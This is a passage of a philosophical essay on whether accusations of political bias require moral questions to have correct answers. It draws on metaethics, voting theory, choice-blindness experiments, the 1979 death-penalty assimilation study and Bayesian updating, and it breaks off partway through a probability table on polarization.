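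Kramer (2017), in *There's Nothing Quasi About Quasi-Realism*, makes a similar point against Mackie. If nothing is wrong, then lynching isn't wrong, which sounds very much like a moral opinion. Olson answers that "not wrong" normally suggests "permitted" but doesn't strictly imply it, so an error theorist can say that torture is neither. Jupiter's orbit is also neither wrong nor permitted, because morality doesn't apply to it. Kramer replies that Mackie's argument gives no reason to treat human actions like planets, because Mackie objected to mysterious demands and a permission isn't a demand.

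The more ambitious claim is harder to defend than the simpler one. "Abortion is objectively wrong" can mean that abortion would be wrong even if nobody thought so, which is a moral claim. But *Ronald Dworkin and the External Sceptic* argues that such statements can also be read in other ways. In an online exchange with his critics, Dworkin (1997) agreed that finding a moral reading doesn't rule out a non-moral one. He said he had considered every non-moral reading he could find or imagine, and that it was now up to the other side to propose a better one.

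The philosopher Michael Otsuka (1996) gave the best reply, because it gives the sceptic a reason that isn't a moral opinion. He suggests that societies need strong rules against killing and torture, and that these rules are stronger if people believe they are objectively valid. Societies without such beliefs would tend not to survive. People would therefore come to think that morality is objective whether or not it is. Much less depends on table manners, and few people now think that eating with one's fingers would be rude even if nobody minded.

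Otsuka compares this to being at a party and suddenly feeling certain that life is pointless. A friend says that someone has probably put LSD in the drinks. The feeling may be much stronger than any belief about the drinks, but its strength doesn't rebut the friend's suggestion, because the drug would explain why the feeling is so strong. Dworkin replied that the bare possibility of having taken a drug can't be a reason to give up a belief, or we would have to give up all our beliefs.

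That is true, but it is more than a bare possibility that social needs have influenced people's moral beliefs. Otsuka's explanation should make us less confident that morality is objective, but it doesn't show that moral questions have no answers, and Otsuka doesn't say it does. On its own, it supports uncertainty, which is where Dworkin thought we should start.

Anyone who uses the third premise to defend Daniel therefore has to argue for it, as Mackie did. We can also ask how Daniel came to believe that moral questions have no answers. If he says so only when Ruth is winning, and on other days is quite sure that slavery was wrong, he probably reached this opinion badly too.

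### Votes as beliefs and votes as preferences

Political theorists have a similar disagreement about voting. Suppose Ruth and Daniel's state holds a referendum on whether abortion should remain legal. Daniel's vote might express a belief about which law is right, or only what he wants.

On the second understanding, the purpose of an election is to combine people's preferences fairly. The mathematician Kenneth May proved in 1952 that majority rule is the only method for choosing between two options that meets four conditions. The method must always give a result (possibly a tie), treat all voters alike, treat both options alike, and make an option that is tied or ahead win if a single voter switches to it. None of these conditions refers to a correct result, so on this understanding, if the referendum meets them, the voters have nothing further to get right or wrong.

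Joshua Cohen defended the other understanding in "An Epistemic Conception of Democracy" (1986). He held that decisions can be correct by a standard, such as justice or the common good, that doesn't depend on the vote. In his view, votes express beliefs about what meets that standard, and people should adjust their beliefs when other people's opinions give them evidence. David Estlund, in *Democratic Authority* (2008), also holds that political decisions can be better or worse by a standard independent of the procedure. He points out that if only fairness mattered, we could toss a coin between the options, since that gives everyone equal influence. Most people would think this a terrible way to make laws, which suggests that they want elections to do more than treat voters equally.

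If votes state beliefs, a bias that voters share can make the majority much more likely to choose the worse law. Suppose 101 people vote independently, and each has a 60 per cent chance of choosing the better of two laws. The majority will choose it about 98 per cent of the time, by a theorem that the Marquis de Condorcet published in 1785. But if a common prejudice lowers each person's chance to 40 per cent, the majority will choose it only about 2 per cent of the time. Real voters influence each other too much for these figures to describe an election, and Estlund does not rest his case on the theorem, but the example shows what it would mean for an electorate to be biased about a question of justice.

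If votes are only preferences, Daniel can't be biased just for wanting abortion to be legal, though he can still be biased about the facts behind that preference, such as whether a ban would reduce the number of abortions.

Cohen's and Estlund's views don't depend on moral realism. Someone who agrees with Blackburn can also say that a majority has chosen an unjust law. People who lose referendums on moral questions often say this, and not just that they were outvoted, so they seem to treat votes as beliefs that can be wrong. It is less clear whether people think about moral questions this way when they aren't angry about a result.

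### Whether most people think moral questions have answers

In one of three experiments in *The psychology of meta-ethics*, Goodwin and Darley (2008) gave 76 people, nearly all Princeton undergraduates, 26 statements about facts, morality, social conventions and taste, and asked whether there could be a correct answer as to whether each was true. For the statement that robbing a bank to pay for an expensive holiday is morally bad, 83 per cent said yes, but only 22 per cent did for the statement that abortion for any reason is permissible before the third month of pregnancy. By comparison, 25 per cent thought there could be a correct answer about whether Shakespeare was a better writer than Dan Brown, and 34 per cent about whether CNN has better news coverage than Fox News.

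The participants then learned that someone had disagreed with them about a few of the statements. They said whether that person must be mistaken. Goodwin and Darley combined the two answers into a score from 1 to 3, with 3 the most objective. Moral statements averaged 2.60, close to the 2.70 for factual statements and far above the 1.43 for statements of taste.

The high score shows how people think about moral claims that hardly anyone disputes. For the second stage, the experimenters chose statements that each participant felt strongly about. Nearly everyone was asked about cheating on a lifeguard exam and most about robbing a bank, but nobody was asked about abortion. Large majorities said there could be no correct answer on the three most politically controversial statements, which concerned abortion, assisted dying and stem cell research.

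Only nine of the 76 people gave the same answer for all eight moral statements. People were also more likely to treat a moral claim as objective if they agreed with it strongly. That is a strange reason because, as Goodwin and Darley note, someone can have no idea whether Mars is bigger than Venus and still be sure that one of them is. In a 2012 follow-up, Beebe reports, Goodwin and Darley found that people also treated a moral claim as more objective when they thought others agreed with it. So when people say that abortion has no correct answer, they may partly be responding to how much argument there is about it. Some may have meant only that nobody can prove the answer, which Dworkin wanted to keep separate from the claim that there is no answer.

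Later research suggests that people's views on whether moral questions have correct answers are more mixed. The National Humanities Center's *Do People Actually Believe in Objective Moral Truths?* (2010) describes a study in which two characters disagreed about whether an act was morally bad. Participants did not overwhelmingly say that one of them had to be wrong, and those who were more open to new experiences were more likely to say that neither had to be. In a 2011 study, Hagop Sarkissian and colleagues found that people were less inclined to say that someone had to be wrong when the two sides came from very different cultures, and less still when one came from another planet. Sarkissian's later survey of such research, *Aspects of Folk Morality*, calls ordinary people's views on the matter "woolier" than most philosophers had assumed. Pölzler (2016) re-examines four early studies that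 seemed to show a tendency towards realism, including Goodwin and Darley's, and notes that most of the newer research seems to show the opposite.

None of this can show whether the question of abortion has a correct answer, any more than a survey could show whether Mars is bigger than Venus. But it means Ruth shouldn't assume she knows whether Daniel thinks it has one. She could ask him whether people who disagree with him about abortion are mistaken. If he says they are, he can't defend himself against a charge of bias by saying the question has no correct answer.

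## Choosing the standard that biased reasoning departs from

Suppose a judge can sentence a burglar to between one and five years in prison. Few people would say that a particular burglary deserves exactly 31 months, so there may be no single correct sentence within that range. But if the judge regularly gives men six months more than women with the same record for the same crime, most people would call the judge biased. They wouldn't need to know whether the men's sentences are too long or the women's too short.

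This is a problem for the objection's first premise, that bias is systematic departure from a correct answer. The judge has departed from some standard other than the correct number of months.

### Bias as departure from a norm

In *Bias: A Philosophical Study* (2022), Thomas Kelly argues that bias, in the sense people object to, is typically a systematic departure from a genuine norm or standard of correctness. A norm is genuine if people really ought to follow it, and not just because it is customary. If every other judge in the county gives men longer sentences than women, a judge who treats them equally departs from local custom but isn't biased.

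Truth is only one such norm. Johnson (2024) notes in *Varieties of Bias* that the norms can be moral, practical or epistemic (concerned with what to believe). The sentencing judge breaks a norm of impartiality, and so does a referee who favours the home team whenever a call is too close for the rules to settle.

The norms also vary with a person's role. In its review of Kelly's book, Public Discourse (2023) describes Frieda, who is certain before a trial begins that the defendant is guilty. If she is the judge, she is biased. If she is a witness, and is certain because she saw him commit the crime, she is not. Her belief could be equally true in both cases, but a judge owes the defendant an open mind and a witness doesn't. (A critic of the example points out that a judge might manage to set her conviction aside and decide on the evidence in court. That seems right, but no one would ask it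 of a witness.)

A defender of the objection could use the third premise against Kelly. "Judges ought to be impartial" is itself a claim about values, so if such claims are never correct, impartiality is not a genuine norm and the judge has not departed from one. This reply is consistent but hard to accept, because it also implies that corrupt referees and judges who take bribes have not departed from a genuine norm. It also gives Daniel little help against Ruth if he accepts the norm himself. If he complains when she dismisses a study without reading it, she can hold him to the same rule, whatever philosophers conclude about where rules come from.

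Kelly doesn't think that biased people always should have acted differently. Public Discourse recounts a case in which terrorists threaten to murder a basketball referee's family unless he fixes a championship game. If he obeys, his calls are biased, but he morally ought to make them. Few partisans have such a strong excuse, but the case shows that calling an act biased is different from saying that the person shouldn't have done it.

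### Objections to Kelly's account

A basketball referee has to distinguish two fouls. In charging, an attacker runs into a defender who is already in position. In blocking, a defender steps sideways into the attacker's path. Kelly imagines an incompetent referee who confuses the two at random, and says this referee isn't biased because the errors aren't systematic.

A reviewer of the book changed the example slightly, imagining a referee who calls charging every time a defender steps sideways, equally often for both teams. These errors are systematic departures from the rules of basketball, so the referee seems biased on Kelly's definition. But neither team gains, and most spectators would say only that the referee doesn't know the rules.

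Errors in logic raise the same difficulty. Suppose someone reasons that if executions deter murder, murders will fall when executions resume. Murders did fall, so they conclude that executions deter murder. The conclusion doesn't follow, because murders may have fallen for another reason. Someone who makes this mistake on every subject, including why their car won't start, is illogical but doesn't seem biased. Nor does the person in Johnson's example, who always pronounces "Gödel" as "girdle".

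Kelly has a general reply to cases of this kind. He says that he is offering an explication, the philosopher Rudolf Carnap's word for a tidier replacement for an everyday idea, and that an explication may differ from ordinary usage at the margins. The reviewer answered that logical errors are too important to count as marginal.

Kelly's more helpful point is that typical biases involve treating like cases differently. The referee who doesn't know the rules treats both teams alike, and the illogical person is equally illogical about executions and cars. If that person made the mistake only when the conclusion suited them, we would call it bias without hesitation. Kelly doesn't think like cases always require like treatment, since a donkey exactly between two identical bales of hay should still pick one. But to judge a charge of bias against a political opponent, it seems sensible to look for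 both a norm that the person has broken and a side that benefits when they break it.

The objection from misleading evidence is harder to answer. People once believed that the sun goes round the earth, which is how it looks. Their error was systematic, but they were following their evidence. The reviewer concludes that the norm for belief is to fit the evidence, and that truth is what we aim at but not itself a norm.

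Kelly accepts the conclusion that the reviewer finds absurd. In the abstract of a talk, *Some Surprising Truths about Bias*, Kelly claims that people's social environment can make them biased even if their minds are working impeccably, and that sometimes only an irrational person could avoid bias. Suppose a man's only newspaper reports every crime by an immigrant and no crime by anyone else. If he reasons carefully from what he reads, he will think immigrants far more dangerous than they are, and it is natural to call his view of them biased.

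But it would be misleading to accuse him of confirmation bias unless he chose the newspaper because it agreed with him. Whatever we decide about the word, telling someone that he has been misled is different from accusing him of misleading himself, and someone who is told only that he has been misled may be willing to read another newspaper.

Johnson defends a rival account in which bias isn't bad in itself. Evidence almost always fits more than one conclusion, and a bias is whatever leads us to one of them. For example, our visual system assumes that light comes from above, so a suitably shaded circle on a flat page looks like a bump. Without such assumptions we could hardly see anything. Kelly's *In Defense of Bias* (2025) replies that many typical cases of bias are not best understood as ways of settling what the evidence leaves open. One example seems to be a referee who plainly sees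 a foul by the home team and lets it go.

Kelly allows a second, neutral sense of "bias" for things like biased coins, and uses it to deal with some apparent counterexamples. Berker (2025), in *Comments on Kelly*, argues that the distinction doesn't deal with them, and that we should be suspicious of the idea that "bias" has any neutral sense. Kelly answers that not every neutral use of the word is a misuse. The coin example seems to support Kelly, since people don't usually disapprove of a coin for being biased, though someone who wanted a fair toss might.

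"Biased" can have a neutral sense, which mostly causes trouble in an argument. Ruth tells Daniel "You're biased" as a criticism. If he asks what he has done wrong, and she says she meant only that he leans towards abolition, she has withdrawn the criticism while appearing to repeat it, because everyone with an opinion leans one way.

### Five standards for political reasoning

If Ruth means it as a criticism, she should be able to say which standard Daniel has violated. There are at least five candidates, and only the standard of truth plainly requires value questions to have correct answers.

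| Standard | How Daniel might break it | Does it need a correct answer to the value question? |
|---|---|---|
| Truth | His mistakes mostly favour abolishing executions | Yes, if the belief is about values |
| Fit with evidence | He is surer that executions don't deter than his evidence allows | No, if the belief is about facts |
| Consistency | He drops a principle when it helps Ruth | No |
| Impartiality | He gives some people's interests less weight for no good reason | No, but it needs a view about which reasons are good |
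| His own goals | He supports a policy that defeats what he wants | No |

**Truth** is the most obvious standard, and the least useful in the middle of an argument. It also fails to identify bad reasoning that happens to reach a true conclusion. Public Discourse describes a pollster who interviews a thousand people from one small Californian city, which by luck is perfectly representative of the whole country. The result is accurate, but the pollster's method is still unreliable.

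**Fit with evidence** explains what the pollster did wrong, and Ruth can apply it to Daniel's belief about deterrence without knowing whether executions deter. The standard needs to cover how people gather evidence as well as what they conclude from it. Otherwise someone who reads ten articles on one side and none on the other could meet the standard by believing what those ten articles support.

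It is less clear how this standard applies to a question like whether murderers deserve to die. Some philosophers treat our considered reactions to particular cases as a kind of evidence. One such reaction is the nearly universal sense that it is wrong to punish someone for a crime they didn't commit. But if there is no correct answer about what people deserve, these reactions can't be evidence for one. Anyone who accepts the third premise will probably have to apply this standard only to questions of fact.

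People's judgments can be checked for consistency even if there is no fact of the matter. If Daniel says that the state has no business killing prisoners, and then cheers when another country hangs a deposed dictator, he owes Ruth an explanation, even if she doesn't know whether hanging dictators is wrong. Researchers can look for inconsistency by giving people the same case and changing only which side it helps.

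Unfortunately, Daniel can usually make himself consistent by adding an exception. He might say that the state may kill only people who would otherwise return to power and kill thousands more. He may have thought that distinction through or invented it a moment ago, and we can't tell which from his words alone. It would help to know whether he would apply it to a dictator he liked. Inconsistency is also common, and often has nothing to do with bias. Most of us have never checked all our beliefs against each other, and the contradictions we haven't noticed needn't favour anybody.

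**Impartiality** requires more than consistency. The sentencing judge could consistently follow a rule that men always get six extra months, but this would still be unfair, because a burglar's sex is no reason for a longer sentence. Impartial treatment can also be bad. One of the American football coach Vince Lombardi's players reportedly said that Lombardi treated them all the same, like dogs, which is impartial between the players but not a good way to treat them.

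To use this standard, we have to know whose interests count and which differences matter, and sometimes that is what people are arguing about. Ruth could accuse Daniel of being partial towards women and against fetuses. He would reply that a fetus in early pregnancy doesn't have interests of the same kind, but whether it does is what they disagreed about in the first place.

Partiality is sometimes admirable, too. Public Discourse describes a mother who can save only one of two drowning children and chooses a stranger's son over her own daughter because his prospects are better. Most people would find this appalling, though they would think differently of a lifeguard who made the same choice. Daniel may be entitled to care more about his own family or town when deciding what he wants from a government. But his affection for them doesn't improve a study's methods, so it doesn't excuse favoring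 one study over another.

The remaining standard, **service to a person's own goals**, avoids many of these arguments by taking the goals as given. If Daniel wants fewer violent deaths but supports a policy that will cause more of them, he has gone wrong by a measure he chose.

### Voting by one's own values

The political scientists Richard Lau and David Redlawsk tried to measure this in "Voting Correctly" (1997). They called a vote correct if it was the one the person would have cast with full information. Correctness depends on the voter's own values, so two people can vote correctly for opposing candidates.

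Lau and Redlawsk ran mock presidential campaigns on a computer. Headlines about the candidates scrolled down the screen, and participants chose which to open, but there was too much information for anyone to read it all. After voting, participants were given time to study the candidates without rushing, and most then said they would still vote the same way.

No one can do this for a whole country, so Lau and Redlawsk also devised a calculation that uses ordinary election surveys. It compares voters' stated party loyalties and positions on issues with what the candidates stand for, to find which candidate suits each voter best. They calculated that about 75 per cent of voters had voted correctly in the five American presidential elections from 1972 to 1988.

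That is a respectable figure, given how little most people know about politics. It is less impressive because a coin toss between two candidates would be correct about half the time. The measure also can't show why the other quarter went wrong. Some may just have been busy, while others may have ignored unwelcome news about a candidate they liked, which would be confirmation bias.

Stanovich applies a similar standard to a more heated question in Quillette's *Are Trump Voters Irrational?*. He had just published a book on measuring rationality, and after the 2016 election, he writes, friends and colleagues kept asking him to confirm that Donald Trump's supporters were irrational. He replied that they were no less rational than Hillary Clinton's.

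Stanovich begins by distinguishing instrumental rationality, which is acting so as to get what one wants, from epistemic rationality, which is having beliefs that match the world. He rejects the common complaint that poorer Americans act against their own interests by voting Republican when Democrats would give them more government benefits. The theory of rational choice, he argues, doesn't require people to want money. Well-paid Democrats who vote for higher taxes also vote against their financial interests, and they don't consider themselves irrational.

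Stanovich grants, for the sake of argument, that Trump's temperament made him a worse candidate. But voters also cared about his outlook, which put the country and its citizens first, while Clinton's emphasised global problems and the concerns of particular groups. There is no theory of how to weigh temperament against outlook. Stanovich asks Democrats to imagine an election between Ted Cruz, a conservative Republican senator, and Al Sharpton, a civil rights activist on their own side whom he presents as less fit for office. A substantial number admit that they would vote for Sharpton, citing the Supreme Court, abortion and guns. Stanovich thinks that would be quite rational, and that Trump's voters made the same kind of choice.

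This is a good reply to anyone who thinks the vote alone proves irrationality. It also means that a Democrat who would excuse Sharpton's temperament can't consistently criticize Republicans for excusing Trump's. But the conversations with Democrats are only illustrative and don't show how common that attitude is, and the argument doesn't apply to a Democrat who would honestly choose Cruz.

A deeper problem is that Stanovich counts the satisfaction of expressing one's values as a goal, even when it requires some sacrifice, and says that nobody can assess whether the expression is worth the sacrifice. If so, it is hard to see how a voter could fail the test. Even someone who votes for a candidate whose policies will ruin them could have been expressing their values. We therefore learn little about voters from the fact that they pass.

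People with sensible goals can still be biased about facts. Stanovich treats this separately, and says that someone who searches only for support for their own position acquires knowledge "in the wrong way", even if what they find is true. He also argues that Trump's voters were not unusually ill-informed, citing among other evidence a 2015 Pew Research Center quiz on current events, in which Republicans answered 8.3 of 12 questions correctly on average and Democrats 7.9. But questions about the route of an oil pipeline or the number of women on the Supreme Court don't test whether people know what their candidate's policies would do, which they would need to know to serve their own goals.

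Near the end of the Quillette essay, Stanovich writes that politics "is not the place to look for objective rightness or wrongness". This claim goes well beyond his argument. Decision theory doesn't identify the right goals, but that doesn't mean there are none.

### Defending answers one never gave

The own-goals standard assumes that people have reasonably stable goals and can report them. Experiments on "choice blindness", the failure to notice that one's choice has been switched, give some reason to doubt this. *Restoring sight in choice blindness* recounts the original experiment, in which people chose the more attractive of two faces and the researchers sometimes handed them the other photograph by sleight of hand. Participants noticed only 13 per cent of the switches. The rest of the time, they appeared to accept the face they had rejected and gave reasons for choosing it.

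Hall, Johansson and Strandberg tried this with moral opinions in *Lifting the Veil of Morality* (2012). They stopped 160 people in a park and asked them to rate their agreement with 12 statements on a scale from one to nine. Some people rated general principles and others topical issues, such as whether the government should be forbidden to monitor e-mail on a large scale to combat crime and terrorism.

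Participants filled in a survey on a clipboard. On the first page, some of the statements they rated were printed on a slip of paper that covered statements saying the opposite. When participants folded the page over the back of the clipboard, the slip stuck to a patch of glue and came off, leaving their ratings beside the opposite statements. Someone who had strongly agreed that the government should be forbidden to monitor e-mail now appeared to have strongly agreed that it should be permitted. The experimenters then asked participants to read out and explain three of their answers, two of which had been reversed.

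Participants missed more than half of the reversals, and 69 per cent missed at least one of their two. Many argued clearly for the opposite of what they had said a few minutes before. They were more likely to notice a reversal if they had felt strongly about the statement, but they still missed almost a third of the reversals where they had chosen one or nine. Those who said they had strong moral opinions in general were no better at noticing reversals than anyone else.

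Hall, Strandberg and colleagues (2013) then used the trick shortly before Sweden's 2010 election, in *How the Polls Can Be Both Spot On and Dead Wrong*. They asked people which of the two main coalitions they supported and how far they agreed with 12 policies that divided the coalitions, such as raising the tax on petrol. With 113 of the participants, the experimenter secretly filled in a second form that favoured the other coalition and stuck it over the first. This altered about seven answers on average. Participants had to explain about four of the altered answers, and corrected only 22 per cent of those. Everyone who corrected an answer assumed they had misread the question or marked the wrong end of the scale, and only one person suspected a trick.

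The experimenter then added up the answers with each participant to see which coalition they favoured. The total favoured the coalition they had not started with for 92 per cent of participants, and all of them accepted the total as their own. Asked again how they would vote, 10 per cent had switched firmly to the other coalition and 19 per cent had gone from a definite preference to none. People whose answers the experimenter left alone hardly changed. Hall and colleagues conclude that 48 per cent were open to changing coalitions, but this includes 12 per cent who were undecided both before and after.

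If Daniel can give a fluent defence of either answer, it is hard to know which of them serves his goals. Policies may be only means. A person who cares about both the climate and rural drivers could argue for a higher or a lower petrol tax without any change in values. But this doesn't explain the survey in the park, where people were no better at noticing reversals of general principles. Participants may have trusted the form more than their memory, which is usually reasonable, since people do tick the wrong box and those running surveys rarely change the answers secretly.

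Later research suggests that people retain more of their original opinions than their explanations indicate. Rieznik, Moscovich and colleagues (2017), in *A massive experiment on choice blindness in political decisions*, repeated the procedure in Argentina and found no change in how people intended to vote. Participants were also less confident of the altered answers, even when they hadn't noticed the alteration. *Restoring sight in choice blindness* reports signs of similar hidden detection in people's behaviour and pupil size. But *Depolarizing American voters* found that false feedback could make Democrats and Republicans see themselves as more open to rival candidates, at least briefly.

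So the experiments show that a single set of survey answers, which Lau and Redlawsk's calculation relies on, can be a poor guide to people's political goals, but not that people have no such goals. The mock elections have a related weakness, because participants said whether they would stand by their vote after they had cast it. People who will defend a choice they never made will presumably also defend one they did make, so some of the votes that looked correct may just have been ones people were unwilling to take back.

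Ruth also shouldn't assume that Daniel came to oppose executions because of the reasons he gives, even if they are excellent. He could have thought of them after reaching his opinion. That wouldn't make them bad reasons, and she still has to answer them.

### When people approve of biased belief

Most accusations of bias assume that everyone thinks beliefs should follow the evidence. *Reconciling scientific and commonsense values to improve reasoning*, a review by the psychologists Cusimano and Lombrozo, suggests that many people don't think so, or don't always. It describes two norms of scientific reasoning. Evidentialism is the rule that people should believe only what they have sufficient evidence for, and objectivity is the rule that they should weigh evidence without regard to their values.

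In one of their studies, participants read about a newly married man whose evidence suggested that he had a high chance of divorce, and they agreed that it suggested this. But they judged him more justified in believing that his chance of divorce was zero than in believing that it was 70 per cent. They were even more inclined to say that he had enough evidence for the first belief than for the second. In another study, a doctor told someone that their spouse was unlikely to recover from an illness. Participants thought this person ought to be more hopeful than the evidence warranted, especially if the participants believed that hope would help the patient or show loyalty.

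Cusimano and Lombrozo distinguish two ways of approving of such beliefs. People may think that a belief's benefits are a reason to hold it, whatever the evidence, or that a kind or loyal belief needs less evidence than a cruel one. Some philosophers defend versions of both. Daniel could use the second to explain why he accepts weak evidence that an executed man was innocent, since it would be terrible to dismiss the claim if it were true. But Ruth could say the same about weak evidence that executions save lives. Both have a terrible mistake to avoid, so this defence doesn't show that either is right to be stricter about the other's evidence.

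People also overestimate how useful biased beliefs are. In a series of experiments, researchers gave participants false feedback partway through a task, such as guessing people's ages, taking a maths test or finding the character Waldo in a crowded picture. They told some participants that they had done well so far and others that they had done badly. The optimists never went on to do better than the pessimists, although other people, who were paid to predict the results accurately, had expected the optimists to do better every time.

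These studies are about marriages, illnesses and puzzles, so we can only guess how lenient people would be about politics. Someone who thinks of their party as a friend may well believe that loyalty requires giving it the benefit of the doubt. Ruth would then gain nothing by proving that Daniel had gone beyond the evidence, because he would agree and see nothing wrong with it.

But whether people approve of bias seems to depend on what the belief is for. When participants read about someone who had already started a small business, they thought that person should be overconfident, because confidence would help them persevere. When the person was still deciding whether to start one, participants thought they should be realistic about their chances. A voter in a referendum on the death penalty is also still deciding, and a mistake would mostly harm other people.

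## Telling bias from different starting beliefs

Ruth called Daniel biased because he found fault with her study before she had finished describing it. But he already believed that executions don't deter murder, and people with good reasons for a belief ought to be suspicious of a study that contradicts it. A chemist who reads that someone has turned lead into gold in a garden shed will rightly assume there has been a mistake. So before calling Daniel biased, Ruth should have considered whether he was reasoning well from a different starting belief.

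### The 1979 death penalty experiment

In the experiment people cite most often on this subject, supporters and opponents of capital punishment both preferred the invented studies that agreed with them. Lord, Ross and Lepper (1979), in *Biased Assimilation and Attitude Polarization*, chose 48 Stanford undergraduates from 151 who had filled in a survey in class. Half supported the death penalty and believed it deterred murder, and the other half opposed it and believed it didn't.

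Each student read about two studies, one finding that the death penalty reduced murder and the other finding the opposite. One study compared murder rates in the same states before and after they adopted the death penalty, and the other compared neighbouring states with and without it. The experimenters varied which method went with which result, so students who preferred one method would not all prefer the same result.

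The students first saw a card giving only a study's result, and said how far it had changed their views. A second card described the method and some criticisms of it. They then rated how well the researchers had conducted the study and how convincing it was, on scales from −8 to 8, and said again how their views had changed. Afterwards they did all of this with the other study. Their average ratings were:

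| | Supporters | Opponents |
|---|---|---|
| How well conducted: study finding deterrence | 1.5 | −2.1 |
| How well conducted: study finding the opposite | −1.6 | −0.3 |
| How convincing: study finding deterrence | 1.4 | −2.1 |
| How convincing: study finding the opposite | −1.8 | 0.1 |

Opponents didn't think much of either study, but they thought a good deal less of the one that contradicted them.

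The students' reports of how their views changed were more surprising. After seeing only the result cards, both groups said they had moved a little towards each result. After reading the details and criticisms, they said they had moved towards their own side, even when the study contradicted it. Overall, supporters reported becoming 1.5 points more favourable to the death penalty and opponents 1.7 points less favourable, though both groups had read the same mixed evidence. Lord and colleagues called this attitude polarization.

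The ratings have held up much better than the polarization. When Guess and Coppock (2020) gave 118 people online the same materials with updated dates, the ratings followed almost the same pattern. The reported polarization was two to three times as large as in 1979. But participants judged for themselves how their opinions had changed, and someone who has just spent ten minutes criticising a study may feel more firmly opposed to it without having changed their opinion.

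Miller, McHoskey and colleagues (1993) also found polarization on capital punishment when they asked people to report how their own views had changed. According to Guess and Coppock, no replication has found it by comparing people's answers before and after reading the evidence. Kuhn and Lao (1996), in *Effects of Evidence on Attitudes*, were a little more favorable to the original result, calling genuine polarization "real but infrequent". They wanted to separate people who moved from a moderate opinion to an extreme one from people who first formed an opinion as they read.

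The original experiment also had no comparison group. Every student read one study on each side, so the experiment couldn't show how students would have answered after reading something else. In *Does Counter-Attitudinal Information Cause Backlash?*, Guess and Coppock randomly assigned 686 people to read different pairs of reports. Some reports found that the death penalty deters crime, some found the opposite and some were inconclusive. They estimated that reading two reports that found deterrence, rather than two that found the opposite, raised belief in deterrence by about one point on a seven-point scale, among both supporters and opponents of the death penalty.

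Support for the death penalty itself moved less. The same change in what people read raised it by about 0.68 points among supporters but, according to *Errata On Guess and Coppock (2020)*, by only about 0.23 points among opponents, an increase that could easily have been chance. We would expect opponents to answer this way if, like Daniel, they would oppose executions even if executions worked.

These are averages, and a few people may have moved the other way. Hostility may also have an effect. Velez and Liu (2024), in *Confronting Core Issues*, asked people which political issues mattered most to them and used a language model to write arguments against their positions. People became more extreme after reading vitriolic arguments, but not polite ones. Daniel will probably be more willing to consider Ruth's study if she doesn't begin by calling him biased.

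The remaining finding from 1979 is that people rate a study more highly when they like its result. The question is whether that is a mistake.

### How far a study should change someone's mind

Bayes' rule, named after the eighteenth-century clergyman Thomas Bayes, gives the change in confidence that a piece of evidence justifies. A person's prior is the probability they give a claim before seeing the evidence. The likelihood ratio is how much more probable the evidence is if the claim is true than if it is false. The rule is simplest when we express probabilities as odds:

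odds after the evidence = odds before the evidence × likelihood ratio

Suppose Ruth thinks the probability that executions deter murder is 0.8, or odds of 4 to 1. Daniel thinks it is 0.2, or odds of 1 to 4. They read a study that found deterrence, and agree that this result was three times as likely if executions deter murder than if they don't. Ruth's odds become 12 to 1, a probability of about 0.92. Daniel's become 3 to 4, or about 0.43.

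Daniel still thinks that executions probably don't deter murder, but he has responded to the study exactly as he should, and his probability that they do has risen by more than Ruth's. She can't conclude that he is ignoring the evidence just because it hasn't convinced him.

This example assumes that they agree about how good the study is, but people often argue about that. Suppose instead that they both start out thinking the study has an even chance of being sound. If it is sound, it has a 90 per cent chance of getting the right answer. If it is unsound, its result is no better than a coin toss. They then learn that it found deterrence.

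Ruth would expect a sound study to find deterrence with probability 0.8 × 0.9 + 0.2 × 0.1 = 0.74. An unsound one would find it with probability 0.5. She thinks a sound study was more likely to produce this result, so her probability that the study was sound should rise to 0.74 ÷ (0.74 + 0.5), or about 0.60. Daniel would expect a sound study to find deterrence with probability only 0.2 × 0.9 + 0.8 × 0.1 = 0.26, so his probability that it was sound should fall to 0.26 ÷ (0.26 + 0.5), or about 0.34.

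So Ruth thinks the study is probably sound and Daniel thinks it probably isn't, and neither has made a mistake. Similarly, if a thermometer reads 40 degrees during a snowstorm, we conclude, without examining it, that it is broken.

But Ruth and Daniel should still move their odds in the same direction and by the same factor. If executions deter, the study had a 0.7 chance of finding that they do (halfway between 0.9 and 0.5). If they don't, it had a 0.3 chance of finding that they do (halfway between 0.1 and 0.5). The likelihood ratio is 0.7 ÷ 0.3, or about 2.3, so Ruth's probability rises to 0.90 and Daniel's to 0.37. If a second study of the same kind then finds no deterrence, the ratio is 0.3 ÷ 0.7, and both return to their starting probabilities.

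Two such readers in the 1979 experiment would have rated the studies differently, as the students did, but their views would not have moved further apart. Lord and colleagues largely accepted this. They pointed out that a physicist may reasonably trust a new way of measuring the speed of light if it gives the accepted answer and distrust it if it doesn't. They criticised people for then using evidence they had judged by their beliefs to strengthen those same beliefs.

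An extreme version shows why this is a mistake. Suppose Ruth reads one study on each side, decides that the one she likes is certainly sound, and dismisses the other as noise. For her, the first study has a likelihood ratio of 9 and the second has no effect, so her odds rise from 4:1 to 36:1, a probability of 0.97. Daniel does the reverse, and his probability falls to 0.03. Each has used their own opinion to decide which study to believe, then counted that study as independent support for the opinion.

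MacCoun (1998), in *Biases in the Interpretation and Use of Research Results*, argued that not every bias in how people read research breaks a rule of good reasoning. The psychologists Jonathan Baron and John Jost have since made a similar argument against other experiments on partisan bias. This argument is a good defence of Daniel's low opinion of the study, which found a deterrent effect, but it doesn't defend him if reading the study makes him even surer that there is no such effect.

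### How the same evidence can drive people apart

Two people can even move in opposite directions after seeing the same evidence without being irrational. *Bayesian Polarization* (Danenberg, 2026) begins from a proof by Baliga, Hanany and Klibanoff that this can't happen if they disagree about only one question and agree about how probable the evidence would be under each possible answer. It can happen if they also disagree about something else, and Jern, Chang and Kemp gave several examples in 2014.

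Suppose the governor's office announces that executions have reduced murder. Ruth trusts the office, so she becomes more confident that they have. Daniel thinks the governor makes such announcements mainly when the real figures are embarrassing, so he becomes less confident. Both could be following Bayes' rule. But if Daniel merely thought the announcement was worthless, his confidence wouldn't change. For it to fall, he has to think the announcement is more likely if executions don't reduce murder, and Ruth can reasonably ask him why. The students in 1979 had no obvious reason to think this way about researchers they had never heard of.

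Danenberg shows that people can also move apart on two questions at once, even if they agree completely about what the evidence means. Imagine that there is a best economic policy and a best immigration policy, and that each is either liberal or conservative. A liberal starts with these probabilities:

| | Liberal immigration policy is best | Conservative immigration policy is best |
|---|---|---|
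| **Liberal economic policy is best** | 3/8 | 1/4 |
| **Conservative economic policy is best** | 1/4 | 1/8 |

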